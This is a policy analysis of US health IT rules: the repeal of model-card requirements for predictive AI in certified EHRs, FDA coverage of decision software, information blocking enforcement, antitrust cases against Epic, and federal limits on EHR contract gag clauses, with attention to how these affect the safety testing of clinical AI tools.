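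Some opponents of the repeal replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose AI tools, negotiate contracts and investigate safety problems, not for clinicians. This is the better argument about who reads the cards. A nurse responding to an alert doesn't need a description of the training data, but the committee that decided to switch on the alert does. Low use by clinicians is therefore little evidence of whether committees found the cards valuable, though the opponents had no figures on how often committees used them.

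The cost argument is also hard to assess. HHS, the health department, estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. That would help with concentration, and some compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small vendors. But the argument is weaker for ending the cards, because ONC never required vendors to supply a predictive model, and a vendor that supplied none only had to build the fields for its customers to use. Much of the work of writing cards and managing risks fell on vendors with many native tools, so much of the relief will go to them.

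### What the FDA regulates

ONC's argument that safety belongs to the FDA depends on which tools the FDA covers. Congress drew the line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision support software is not a medical device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
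3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A reminder that a patient with diabetes is due for an eye examination meets these conditions if it shows the guideline it is based on. Software that looks for a stroke on a brain scan fails the first condition, so it is a device.

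Predictive models are harder to classify. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a score for the risk of a specific disease as outside the exemption. Its January 2026 replacement is more lenient. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent alerts are still likely to count as devices, because a clinician may not have time to review the reasoning before acting.

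A sepsis alert should therefore normally count as a device, and the 2022 guidance used one as an example. But hospitals ran Epic's first sepsis model for years without FDA clearance, while another company, Prenosis, obtained FDA authorization for its sepsis tool in April 2024. Products with similar purposes can reach patients with very different amounts of outside review.

Other tools fall outside the FDA's device rules. The California letter describes a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book two patients into the same slot. Using the model led clinics to double-book poorer and marginalized patients more often. Scheduling software is not a medical device, but a patient who can't get a proper appointment may go without care. Scribes that only draft notes are generally not devices either, though a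 wrong dose in a note can harm a patient.

For a native predictive tool in this gap, the model card was the main federal requirement that the vendor explain how the tool worked. When the repeal takes effect on December 28, the remaining federal protection will be the nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics. The model card had to include much of this information. Hospitals will still have to look for it after the repeal, but certification will no longer require vendors to supply it.

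ONC's first and third reasons are also hard to reconcile. The FDA exempts some software from review because clinicians can understand and question its recommendations, but ONC is ending the cards partly because clinicians lack the time or training to use technical information about the software. Both could be true, because the reason for one recommendation is easier to follow than a description of the training data. Still, the case for exempting a tool from FDA review is weaker when clinicians are less able to judge it.

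The FDA argument is therefore the weakest of ONC's three reasons for removing the requirement. The lack of proof that the cards improved care is a stronger reason, but it might have justified a shorter card for hospital committees instead, with the definition of the outcome, the full list of inputs and the results of any outside test.

### What hospitals can still ask for

Hospitals can write the same requirements into their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends demanding the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update to the model. A card that describes last year's version may be wrong about the current one. A hospital could also ask for facts that HTI-1 left out, such as every input the model uses.

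Some model cards are voluntary. The California letter reports that the Coalition for Health AI had introduced its own model card at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. Vendors that already have cards may continue to update them, since large customers will probably keep asking for them and sending everyone the same document takes little work.

A small hospital has less bargaining power because it may have no lawyer who specializes in AI contracts and no realistic threat to switch vendors. It is also less likely to have staff who can test the tool. HTI-1 entitled it to the same card as the largest health system in the country. After the repeal, it may get a card only if its vendor chooses to provide one.

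## Control over data, information blocking and the competition cases

A hospital cannot learn from a model card, even a complete one, how well a tool works on its own patients. To find out, someone has to extract the tool's output and the patients' records from the EHR. A company that wants to offer a replacement for the tool needs many of the same records. The EHR vendor's software, fees and contracts affect access for both purposes, so the vendor, like the hospital, has some say over who tests the vendor's AI tools and who competes with them.

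Federal law limits how far either of them can obstruct access to "electronic health information," but that term probably doesn't cover everything a safety tester needs.

### What a tester needs and what the law covers

*Information Blocking 101 Review* (2026), a set of slides from ONC (also called ASTP/ONC), gives the legal definition of electronic health information. The term covers identifiable patient information that belongs in a "designated record set," a term from HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. That set includes medical records, billing records and anything else a provider uses to make decisions about individuals. The definition excludes psychotherapy notes and information compiled for legal proceedings, so it would not cover a file that a hospital's lawyers put together after an AI error.

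Three associations, one of them representing EHR vendors, spent more than two years working out what this means for particular kinds of data. They published their conclusions in *Defining EHI and the Designated Record Set in an Electronic World*, from AHIMA, which represents health information managers. Their interpretation is not binding. It does not mention predictive models or AI scribes, so some of the answers below are inferences from it.

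| What a tester needs | Is it electronic health information? |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results, diagnoses, medications and signed notes | Yes |
| A model's scores | Probably, if staff use them to make decisions |
| A log of alerts and how clinicians responded | No, according to the associations |
| An AI scribe's unsigned draft | Only if someone used it to make a decision |
| The recording of a visit | Perhaps, but the hospital may be able to hand over the transcript instead |
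| The model's formula | No, because it isn't about a patient |

The log of alerts is the most serious omission. If a patient dies of sepsis in a hospital that uses a sepsis model, the log shows whether the model failed to raise an alert or a nurse dismissed one. These faults need different remedies. The associations considered such records, using the example of a drug interaction warning and the clinician's response, and concluded that they were "another type of audit trail" and not health information.

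The status of scores is less certain. A score that prompts a nurse to call a doctor is clearly part of a decision about the patient. But some of the best tests of Epic's sepsis model used scores that staff could not see, and a vendor could argue that nobody uses such scores to make decisions.

To check an AI scribe, a tester would want to compare the recording with the first draft and the note the doctor signed. Only the signed note is clearly covered. The associations treated unsigned notes as drafts that may not count, and they thought a holder that had the same information in two forms, such as an audio file and its transcript, could choose which to supply. That makes sense for a patient who wants to know what the doctor said, but a tester can't find transcription errors from the transcript alone.

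Data stripped of patients' names and other identifiers falls outside the definition. Researchers often prefer such data because it poses less risk to patients' privacy, but the law gives researchers less help in getting it.

None of this stops a hospital from testing a tool if its software lets it extract the scores and logs. Otherwise, the hospital may have to rely on its contract.

### The rule against information blocking

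Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A practice counts as information blocking if it is likely to interfere with access to, or the exchange or use of, electronic health information, unless another law requires it or an exception covers it. Interfering includes discouraging access as well as preventing it, so a vendor can break the rule with a very high price or a long delay. The rule also requires a certain state of mind, which depends on who is responsible:

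| | What they must know | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors of certified EHR software | They know, or should know, that the practice is likely to interfere | Up to $1 million per violation, and possible loss of certification |
| Networks that exchange health records | The same | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Hospitals, doctors and other providers | They know that it is likely to interfere and that it is unreasonable | Lower Medicare payments |

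It is therefore harder to show that a hospital broke the rule than that a vendor did. A hospital that refuses to give a researcher data because it sincerely but mistakenly believes privacy law forbids it may not have broken the rule, while ignorance is less of a defense for a vendor.

The penalties for providers can still be substantial. A penalized hospital loses three-quarters of its annual Medicare payment increase, so a 3% increase would become 0.75%.

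The information blocking rule covers software developers only if they have certified products, so it generally does not apply to companies that sell only AI tools. A hospital could complain about an EHR vendor that withheld data produced by its built-in AI scribe, but usually not about a startup that withheld the same kind of data.

One of ASTP/ONC's examples closely matches the position of third-party AI tools. An EHR vendor sells decision-support software, and a hospital has authorized a competing app to use its records. The vendor's system could let the app write to those records, but the vendor prevents this, either by technical means or by charging exorbitant fees unrelated to its costs. ASTP/ONC considers this likely to be interference. The example covers only cases where the vendor's system can already do what the app needs, and it doesn't suggest that a vendor has to build a new connection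 for a competitor.

The information blocking rules have ten exceptions. Six allow refusing a request or interrupting access, for reasons such as preventing harm, protecting privacy, keeping systems secure or maintaining software. Three deal with how to fulfil a request, what to charge and how to license the technology. The tenth applies to participants in TEFCA, a federally backed framework for exchanging records nationwide.

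The "manner" exception may matter most to AI companies. A vendor should supply data in the way the other company asks, unless it is technically unable to or the two can't agree on terms. It must then offer another way, starting with certified technology that the company specifies. The limits on fees apply to this fallback, but not to a deal for the method the company originally wanted. Suppose a startup asks to put notes into the chart through the same internal connection as the vendor's own scribe, and the two can't agree on a price. The vendor may then be able to comply with the rule by offering a standard connection that does less, while its own scribe keeps the better access.

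### How common blocking was

The main evidence comes from organizations that run regional health information exchanges. These organizations connect many hospitals and EHRs, so they are well placed to notice who makes sharing difficult.

In 2017, Julia Adler-Milstein and Eric Pfeifer published the first national survey of these organizations' leaders in *The Milbank Quarterly*. Sixty leaders responded, 57% of those approached. Half said EHR vendors routinely engaged in information blocking, and a quarter said the same of hospitals and health systems. The most common form among vendors was selling products with limited ability to exchange data.

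Jordan Everson and colleagues published a second survey in 2021, with answers from 89 of 106 eligible exchange organizations. This time 55% reported some blocking by EHR vendors, and 30% reported some by health systems. The most common complaint about vendors was unreasonably high prices, which 42% said they routinely saw. The organizations answered in 2019, before the ban applied to vendors.

These surveys show that obstruction was a familiar problem, but they measure opinions. An exchange organization may regard a price as unreasonable even when the vendor's costs are high, and some of these organizations compete with the vendors' networks. The two figures for vendors also can't show a trend, because one covers routine blocking and the other covers any blocking. A later headline in Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* collection suggests some improvement, with fewer exchanges saying they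 experience blocking.

The surveys were also about moving records between organizations, not testing AI. The closest evidence on AI tools comes from Barker and colleagues' survey, in which digital health companies reported that high fees were a barrier. No comparable survey of safety researchers has covered how often vendors denied them scores or logs.

### Ten years without a penalty

Enforcement has been slow. Vendors had to comply from April 2021, but the health department's inspector general could not fine them until September 2023. Even then, the inspector general's office made clear that it lacked the resources to investigate the large number of complaints, according to Arnold & Porter's *HHS OIG and ASTP Information Blocking Enforcement Alert* (2025). Penalties for providers followed in July 2024.

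The health department announced in September 2025 that it would put more resources into enforcing the ban on information blocking. Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* (2026) reports that the department had received more than 1,600 complaints through its online portal by mid-February 2026, mainly from patients and their representatives. That same month, Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said that the government had taken no enforcement action since Congress passed the ban.

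Keane also said that ONC had begun sending notices to developers. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, dates the announcement to February 11 and describes the recipients as "certain" EHR developers that may have broken the rules on information blocking or data connections. Healthcare Dive (2026) reported that a developer can first dispute a notice and then gets a chance to correct the problem under an agreed plan. ONC would withdraw certification only if the developer neglected the plan.

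Withdrawing certification is a more credible threat against a small vendor than against Epic. Hospitals could lose Medicare money if their vendor lost certification, and in Epic's case this could affect more than 40% of American acute care hospitals. Fining the vendor doesn't put hospitals' Medicare money at risk. The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, and Keane told a conference that "in theory, the penalties could be quite large." But $1 million is a small sum for a company of Epic's size, so the total fine would be significant only if the inspector general counted many violations.

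A complaint about obstructed safety testing might get more attention than most. HHS-OIG's *Information Blocking* page, updated in May 2026, lists among the office's priorities practices that harmed or could have harmed patients, practices that lasted a long time, and practices that the offender knew were blocking. If a model's scores count as electronic health information, a hospital that could show its vendor had withheld them for a year while the model was in use would have a good argument for an investigation.

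ONC had also proposed changes to the information blocking rules in HTI-5 but put off deciding on them, as Vaidya reported. Vendors and AI companies are therefore negotiating access under exceptions that ONC may still rewrite.

### Particle Health's lawsuit

Companies can also sue under competition law. Particle Health, a startup that retrieves and combines medical records for other companies, sued Epic in federal court in New York in September 2024. The two compete in what Particle calls payer platforms, software that lets health insurers retrieve and analyze large numbers of records. Epic launched its platform in 2021 and Particle entered the market in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*.

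Particle alleges that Epic used its control over hospital records to keep a competitor out of this second market. It says setting up new customers used to take less than two days but, after Epic's interference, took more than a month in some cases. Particle also says Epic's statements scared customers away. Epic made some of these statements during a dispute at Carequality, a network whose members retrieve records from one another. Epic had complained there about how Particle's customers used the network.

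Epic calls the lawsuit baseless and says Particle obtained confidential records under false pretenses, which Particle denies. According to PYMNTS, Epic argued that it acted out of legitimate concern for privacy and security. Epic also argued that Particle had not identified a real market that Epic could have monopolized.

In September 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald allowed part of Particle's case against Epic to proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) lists the surviving claims as monopolization, attempted monopolization, using a monopoly in one market to gain power in another, and interference with contracts. The judge dismissed claims of defamation, trade libel, and illegal agreements between Epic and others. Epic pointed out that most of Particle's claims had failed.

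At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would be enough if true, so the ruling did not decide whether Epic did what Particle alleges. Buchwald wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the evidence will support the allegations, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The judge limited the first round of evidence-gathering to how to define the market. "Market definition is the whole ballgame (for now)," Brendan Keeler, a specialist in health data exchange, wrote in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. If payer platforms are just one use of EHR software and not a separate market, the case could fail before anyone examines Epic's conduct in detail.

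### Texas and the Federal Trade Commission

Texas makes broader allegations in a lawsuit that its attorney general, Ken Paxton, filed against Epic in state court in December 2025. Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge to EHR Data Control* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes claims that Epic delays or denies data to competitors, penalizes hospitals that try competing apps, and uses contracts and technical restrictions to discourage hospitals from leaving. Texas wants the court to stop these practices, impose penalties and order structural changes to restore competition.

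Epic called the lawsuit "flawed and misguided." It says its products work with outside systems and that its customers, the health care providers, control access to patient records.

Epic's reply is partly right. Hospitals have their own privacy duties and decide many requests. But a hospital can only grant access that the software makes possible, and the connection it wants to approve may be too expensive. The reply could also matter under the information blocking rule. If a refusal was really the hospital's decision, the government has to prove that the hospital knew it was unreasonable. The government would not have to prove such knowledge in a case against Epic.

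Texas also alleges that Epic's software restricts parents' access to their children's records by default once the children turn 12, in violation of state law. Hospitals may have formal control over such a setting, but busy ones may leave the default in place. The same could happen with settings that determine how long the software keeps an AI model's scores or who can export them.

The Sequoia Project, a nonprofit that promotes health data exchange, lists the lawsuit as pending in its case summary, *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*. The Texas attorney general's office brought the case, and Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that Johnson won the November 2026 election for attorney general. Once in office, he will be able to continue the case, narrow it or settle it. The claims about parents' rights were closely tied to the political priorities of Ken Paxton,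 the outgoing attorney general, so they may be more likely to be dropped than the competition claims.

The FTC is also investigating Epic, according to two anonymous sources cited in *FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026), a Reuters report from August 14. The FTC has sent other health technology companies legal demands for information on how Epic grants or withholds access to data. The agency declined to comment. Epic said, "we do not engage in anticompetitive behavior," and described itself as a leader in connecting with other systems. The FTC can close an investigation without bringing a case, so the report shows only that the agency considers the question worth pursuing.

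### What the cases could change for safety

If Texas won an order that stopped Epic from penalizing hospitals for using competing apps, hospitals could more easily replace a bad AI tool or compare it with another. An order that gave outside scribes the same chart access as Epic's own scribe would also make fair trials between them possible.

A victory for Particle would do less, because its case is about insurers' access to records, and an order limited to payer platforms might not affect scribes or sepsis models. A win could still set a useful precedent, since the claim that a company used its power in hospital records to take over a neighboring market could also be made about AI tools.

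Neither case would give safety testers a right to data, because competition law protects competition between companies, and a university that wants to test a sepsis model isn't competing with Epic. A court could order Epic to treat its competitors fairly without ordering it to release alert logs, publish its own test results or give researchers access to a working copy of its software. Epic's competitors might not want such an order, since researchers could use the same access to test the competitors' tools.

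More competition could make testing harder in one respect, because a study of one model helps fewer hospitals if fewer of them use it. If hospitals used 20 different sepsis models, someone would have to test each one.

Even if Epic won both cases, outsiders might still be unable to test its AI tools properly, because a ruling that the company's restrictions are lawful would not make the tools easier to examine.

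### The privacy argument

Epic has a serious reason to restrict some requests for patient data. Medical records can reveal addictions, pregnancies and mental illness, and nobody can reliably recover them once they have been copied. Exchange networks also depend on trust, because a hospital usually can't check whether a company that requests records for treatment is really treating the patient. One dishonest participant could therefore collect records from many hospitals.

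Epic and several health systems sued the health data network Health Gorilla and other companies over alleged misuse of patient records. One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted to sharing records improperly, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive.

Epic also accused another defendant, SelfRx, which helps people manage chronic conditions, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Epic dropped those claims in June 2026 and that SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. If SelfRx is right, someone may have taken the records in its name, which strengthens the argument for checking identities. The case is also a reason not to cut off a company on suspicion alone.

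Epic's dispute with Particle raises the same concern. To decide what counts as treatment, Carequality (2024) used HIPAA's definition, which covers providing, coordinating or managing health care. Testing an AI model does not fit that definition. Even if the test saved lives, an outside tester who requested records for "treatment" would be misusing the network.

However, testers have safer ways to work. Each hospital can analyze its own records, as those that tested Epic's revised sepsis model did. A hospital can also remove identifiers before releasing records, or let a researcher work under supervision on the hospital's computers. The disputes over improper retrieval involved companies that allegedly used a network to collect records from many places. Those disputes are a good reason to verify who is requesting records and to log what they take, but they do little to justify withholding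 a model's scores from the hospital that uses it.

Privacy also can't explain every restriction that competitors complain about. If a hospital already lets an outside scribe read a patient's chart, letting it add a finished note reveals little more about the patient. A faulty tool with write access could put wrong information in the record, but so could Epic's own scribe. A vendor could address this risk by requiring the same safety tests for its own tools and its competitors'.

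Someone still has to decide which requests are legitimate, and a vendor has a conflict of interest when a request comes from a competitor or from a researcher whose findings may embarrass it. Epic took its complaint about Particle to Carequality, where a panel heard the dispute with help from a technical expert. A similar panel for AI testing could check a researcher's privacy safeguards and tell the vendor which scores and logs to release. The panel would need authority over vendors to be of much use, and Carequality's authority comes from an agreement its members chose to join.

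## Contract terms that limit what users may say

A hospital that gets the data, tests a tool and finds it unsafe still needs to be free to tell other hospitals. Many EHR contracts have included gag clauses, which restrict what customers may say about the software. Many have also included hold-harmless clauses, which shift liability for the product's faults from the vendor to the customer. Since 2020 a federal rule has barred most gag clauses for certified EHR software, but it does not restrict hold-harmless clauses or cover companies that sell only AI tools.

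### How a gag clause works

A gag clause does not have to mention criticism or safety. A contract can define the vendor's confidential information to include the software's screens, its manuals and whatever the customer learns about how it performs, and forbid the customer to disclose any of this without permission. Suppose a nurse finds that the medication screen cuts off long drug names, so that two different drugs look the same. The nurse could still call the system badly designed in a conference talk, but showing the screen, which would let other hospitals check for the same fault, could break the contract.

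The ban can extend to telling the vendor's other customers about a problem, though they are the most likely to have the same fault. Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and David Kreda, a software designer, objected to this in *JAMA* in 2009. According to a Penn Medicine summary, they wrote that most contracts prohibited healthcare organizations from openly disclosing problems with the software, even to others that used the same product.

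Some vendors also insisted on approving screenshots. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (Khairat, Coleman and colleagues, 2018) quotes a chief medical informatics officer whose vendor wanted to see every screenshot before publication. The vendor set out its limits in a document, but the officer could not share that either.

Khairat and colleagues also surveyed 126 professionals who work with health information systems. Only 21% could publish screenshots freely, 7% could do so with permission, 9% weren't sure and 63% could not publish them at all. The survey went to about 3,000 people, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

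Hospitals probably imposed some of these restrictions themselves, in addition to those in vendors' contracts. Fewer than 15% of respondents with access to a commercial EHR could publish without restriction, but about half of those with open-source or in-house systems also faced restrictions. A hospital that built its own system has no EHR vendor to impose them.

### Who pays for the mistake

Koppel and Kreda were equally concerned about liability. Vendors relied on a legal doctrine that treats clinicians as "learned intermediaries", trained people who should catch a product's mistakes before they reach the patient. The vendors argued that they do not practice medicine, so clinicians should be liable for errors that faulty software leads them to make.

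That is reasonable when a clinician can see the error, but much less so for some of Koppel and Kreda's examples. In one, software confused pounds with kilograms when calculating a dose from a patient's weight. A child who weighs 44 pounds weighs 20 kilograms, so software that read the 44 as kilograms would recommend 2.2 times the right dose. A careful doctor might notice that. In another example, the software wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies, and a doctor is unlikely to notice a missing warning.

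Together, the two kinds of clause remove much of a vendor's financial incentive to repair dangerous faults quickly. Such a fault normally costs the vendor money through claims for damages and lost sales. A hold-harmless clause shifts the cost of claims to the hospital, and a gag clause reduces lost sales by preventing the hospital from warning other buyers.

Liability can also discourage a hospital from disclosing software errors, even without a gag clause. If its staff repeatedly record the same error and the hospital keeps using the software, those records may help a patient's lawyer. A hospital that bears all the liability therefore has a reason not to search thoroughly for errors, or at least not to publish them.

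Vendors should not be liable for every harm. Koppel and Kreda accepted that a vendor is not to blame when customers misuse its product or when nobody could have known the relevant medical facts in advance. Hospitals also set up their software differently, which is one reason hospitals on the same EHR got such different scores on Leapfrog's test of prescription warnings. Koppel and Kreda objected to blanket clauses that make the customer liable even if its staff followed the vendor's instructions exactly. They proposed giving the organizations that inspect hospitals more power over contract terms.

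Some people inside the industry also objected to these clauses. Aller and Weiner reported in *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* that a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association had called them unethical. The task force's paper, by Goodman, Berner and colleagues, had co-authors from the vendors GE Healthcare and Siemens.

### The contracts that Politico obtained

Contracts are usually private, so it is hard to find out how common gag clauses were. In 2015 the news organization Politico used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts from healthcare providers in New York, California and Florida. MedCity News lists the six vendors as Epic, Cerner, Siemens, Allscripts, eClinicalWorks and Meditech. Ten of the 11 contracts contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information about the software from the public, according to *Investigation reveals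 'gag clauses' built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Vendors replied that the terms were aimed only at breaches of intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them. An opinion piece in RealClearHealth, *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015), went further and called the idea that contracts barred doctors from complaining a "misimpression". It drew on conversations with attorneys who had negotiated hundreds of EHR contracts and had never seen a ban on disparaging the product. It argued that doctors could criticize an EHR in public as long as they did not violate the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property.

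This probably describes the contracts accurately, but it does not answer the concern about safety. If doctors are allowed to call a system dangerous but not to show the screen that makes it dangerous, they can't give other hospitals much to act on. Vendors rarely invoked the terms, but that is not very reassuring, because they would have had little need to if hospitals' lawyers read the contract and told researchers to leave the screenshots out.

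Raj Ratwani, who studies EHR safety at MedStar Health, did not blame contracts alone. He said in Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare’s EHR Usability Problem* that people couldn't speak openly "either because of the clauses, or because of intimidation or some other factor."

Eleven contracts from three states can't establish a national rate, and WBUR (2019) reported that there was no official count. But the sample is more informative than its size suggests, because it includes contracts from the three largest vendors, Epic, Cerner (now Oracle Health) and Meditech, and a vendor is likely to offer similar terms to many customers. The same number of contracts would reveal very little in a market with hundreds of small vendors.

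### What the federal rule protects

Congress addressed gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which also banned information blocking. The act made free communication about EHR software a condition of certification, and ONC set out the details in a rule that took effect on June 30, 2020. According to ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification*, the office delayed enforcement until April 5, 2021.

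The text, *§ 170.403 Communications* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, bars vendors from restricting communication about six subjects:

- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the vendor's business practices in exchanging health information
- how customers have used the software

ONC interprets these subjects broadly. Its *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) counts alerts and decision support as part of usability. It also protects information about switching costs and about ways the software "did not function as was represented by the developer." That last phrase closely fits the 2021 Michigan study's finding that Epic's sepsis model performed much worse than Epic had reported.

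A vendor cannot restrict some communications at all, even if they reveal trade secrets. These include disclosures that the law requires and reports of hazards to government agencies, accreditation organizations or patient safety organizations. People can also tell government agencies about cyberattacks or information blocking, and tell ONC about a vendor's violations of the certification rules. These protections cover the vendor's own employees, so an engineer who discovers a dangerous fault can report it to the FDA.

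A journal article, a conference talk or a call to another hospital gets more limited protection. The vendor may impose five kinds of restriction on these. The AI examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from the rule:

| What the vendor may restrict | Limits on the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by its own employees and contractors | A hospital that developed its own EHR can't use this to silence staff who use it | A vendor engineer's blog post about an AI scribe |
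| Information about parts of the software that users don't see | None specific to this category | The formula of a sepsis model |
| Use of its intellectual property | No broader than necessary, and must allow fair use of copyrighted work | Republishing a whole manual |
| Screenshots and video | May limit the amount and forbid alterations, but not annotation or resizing | Twenty screenshots to show one wrong dose |
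| What customers learn while testing a product before release | Ends when the vendor releases the product | A hospital's early results with a new model |

The second restriction is the most important for AI. ONC's guide lists background algorithms and software documentation as examples of what users don't see. A hospital can therefore publish how often a sepsis alert was wrong, since the alert appears on the screen, but the vendor may be able to stop it from publishing the model's weights or internal test results. The Michigan researchers complained about confidential performance documents of this kind, and the rule does not require vendors to release them.

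Silent tests, in which staff never see the model's scores, are harder to classify. Researchers at Mass General Brigham evaluated Epic's revised sepsis model this way. A vendor could argue that such scores are not part of the software that users see. The hospital could reply that the model's accuracy is part of the hospital's experience of acquiring and using the product, which the guide protects. The hospital's argument is probably stronger, but a cautious hospital lawyer might still hesitate.

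Twenty healthcare organizations are helping to validate Epic's Curiosity model before its release. If the rule on early testing covers Curiosity, Epic could forbid them to discuss what they learn until the release, but it could not stop them from reporting a hazard to a government agency. Such a restriction is reasonable because early versions have faults that the developer is still fixing, and testers might otherwise be slower to join. But other hospitals may have to decide whether to adopt the model before its testers can discuss their findings.

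A vendor has to remove gag clauses from an old contract only when it next renews the contract or changes it for another reason. Until then, it must tell the affected customers every year that it will not enforce the clauses. If it does enforce one, it risks losing its certification.

The rule also forbids retaliation and intimidation. A vendor may still respond to false statements and sue over infringement of its intellectual property, and ONC does not automatically treat such a lawsuit as retaliation. A university could probably afford to defend itself, but a nurse at a small hospital might decide not to share a screenshot because of the risk of being sued.

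HTI-5, the rule that repeals the model card requirement, appears to leave these protections in place. The table of contents of the final rule, which ONC released in October 2026, lists five conditions of certification, and communications is not among them. ONC's December 2025 proposal listed the same five. Because Congress created the communications condition, ONC probably couldn't abolish it without a new law, although it could rewrite the exceptions.

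### Which AI tools the rule covers

According to ONC's guide, the rule applies to companies with certified software and to their conduct regarding that software. Many AI companies have no certified product. Suppose a hospital tries two AI scribes, one from its EHR vendor and one from a startup with no certified product, and both add a penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have to a draft note. If the vendor's scribe is part of its certified EHR, the vendor can't stop a doctor from publishing the faulty draft, but the startup can if its contract with the hospital contains a gag clause. The startup's contract could also ban the hospital from publishing any comparison of the two scribes, as some licences for ordinary business software ban publishing benchmark results.

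The rule also may not cover everything an EHR vendor sells. The guide suggests that it would not apply to a scribe offered as a separate, uncertified product. This distinction is strange, because a doctor who sees the scribe's draft in the chart can't tell which parts of the software are certified. ONC last amended the rule's text in November 2020, before hospitals had today's scribes, and the text doesn't mention them.

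Absorbing AI tools into EHRs could therefore make it easier for users to discuss the tools' problems. A hospital that replaces a startup's sepsis model with one in its certified EHR gains a federal right to discuss the model's failures. HTI-5 will remove a similar advantage involving model cards, but the right to discuss failures should remain as long as the model is part of the certified product.

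Faults that involve two companies are the hardest to disclose. An outside scribe may put a wrong dose in a note because it transcribed the doctor's words incorrectly or because the EHR sent it an outdated medication list. The hospital would be free to publish the EHR's part in the error but might need the scribe company's permission to publish the rest. Even sharing a single screenshot can raise this problem, because the rule lets an EHR vendor protect other companies' intellectual property in its software as well as its own.

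A hospital can avoid some of this by copying the federal terms into its contracts with AI companies. A startup eager to win a large health system as a customer will probably agree. A small hospital has less bargaining power, and it may not realize that the protection it has for its EHR doesn't cover the startup's tool.

### Screenshots before and after the ban

Bapna, Miller and Ratwani (2023) conducted the main test of the rule's effect in *Electronic health record “gag clauses” and the prevalence of screenshots*. They searched a medical database for American articles on EHR usability and safety and counted those with a screenshot of a design or technical problem. Two of the researchers also judged whether each of the other articles described a problem that a screenshot would have made clearer.

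| | 2015–2019 | 2020–April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles | 79 | 40 |
| Contained a screenshot | 6 (7.6%) | 3 (7.5%) |
| Had none but would have benefited from one | 8 (10.1%) | 8 (20%) |
| Other articles | 65 | 29 |

The share of articles with screenshots did not change. Before the count, Ratwani had challenged people to find even one screenshot in the hundreds of articles on the subject. The six from before the ban show that publishing a screenshot was possible, though rare.

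These numbers are too small to show that the rule failed. With 40 articles, a 95% confidence interval for the later rate runs from about 3% to 20%, so the true rate could have doubled without the study detecting it. Most articles also had no obvious use for a screenshot. Among those that contained or needed one, the share with a screenshot fell from 6 of 14 to 3 of 11, but a difference of one or two articles would change that result too.

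Another weakness is that the later group starts in January 2020, six months before the rule took effect and 15 months before ONC began to enforce it. Researchers can take a year or more to finish a study and get it published, so some in this group must have written their articles under the old terms. Bapna and colleagues acknowledge that publication delays could have biased the result. A count that began in 2022 would be a much fairer test.

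Slow contract renewal probably explains less, because vendors could not safely enforce gag clauses that remained in old contracts after June 2020. Those clauses could still mislead a researcher who had never seen the vendor's annual notice, which may have gone to the hospital's legal department. Bapna and colleagues suggest that authors and publishers may have been confused about the rule. In a later summary of the study, the American Medical Association advised health systems, vendors and journal editors to teach people about the rule, which suggests that the association still thought too few people knew about it.

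Habit and journal practice are also plausible explanations. Researchers who spent years describing screens in words may have continued to do so. Editors who receive an article without a screenshot may not think to ask for one, and Bapna and colleagues recommend that journals start asking. Some hospitals may also have policies against publishing screenshots. The federal rule binds hospitals that developed their own certified EHR but not those that bought one from a vendor, so buyers could have kept such policies.

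Bapna and colleagues also mention fear of retaliation. Hospitals depend on their EHR vendor for repairs and upgrades, so they may not want to embarrass it even when the law protects them. This explanation is the most closely connected to concentration, because a hospital that could easily change vendors would have less to fear. The study can't test it, since researchers who fear a vendor are unlikely to say so in an article.

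How protected hospitals feel depends partly on enforcement. A vendor that breaks the rule risks its certification, but, as with information blocking, that threat is weak against a vendor as large as Epic. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* examined federal settlements involving six EHR vendors, whose products were used by at least 76,831 clinicians. Most of the settlements concerned alleged kickbacks, but some concerned claims that a vendor had misrepresented its software to get it certified. Vendors have had to attest twice a year that they comply with the communications rule, so prosecutors might be able to bring a similar case over a false attestation. However, attestations are among the conditions listed in HTI-5, so this duty may change.

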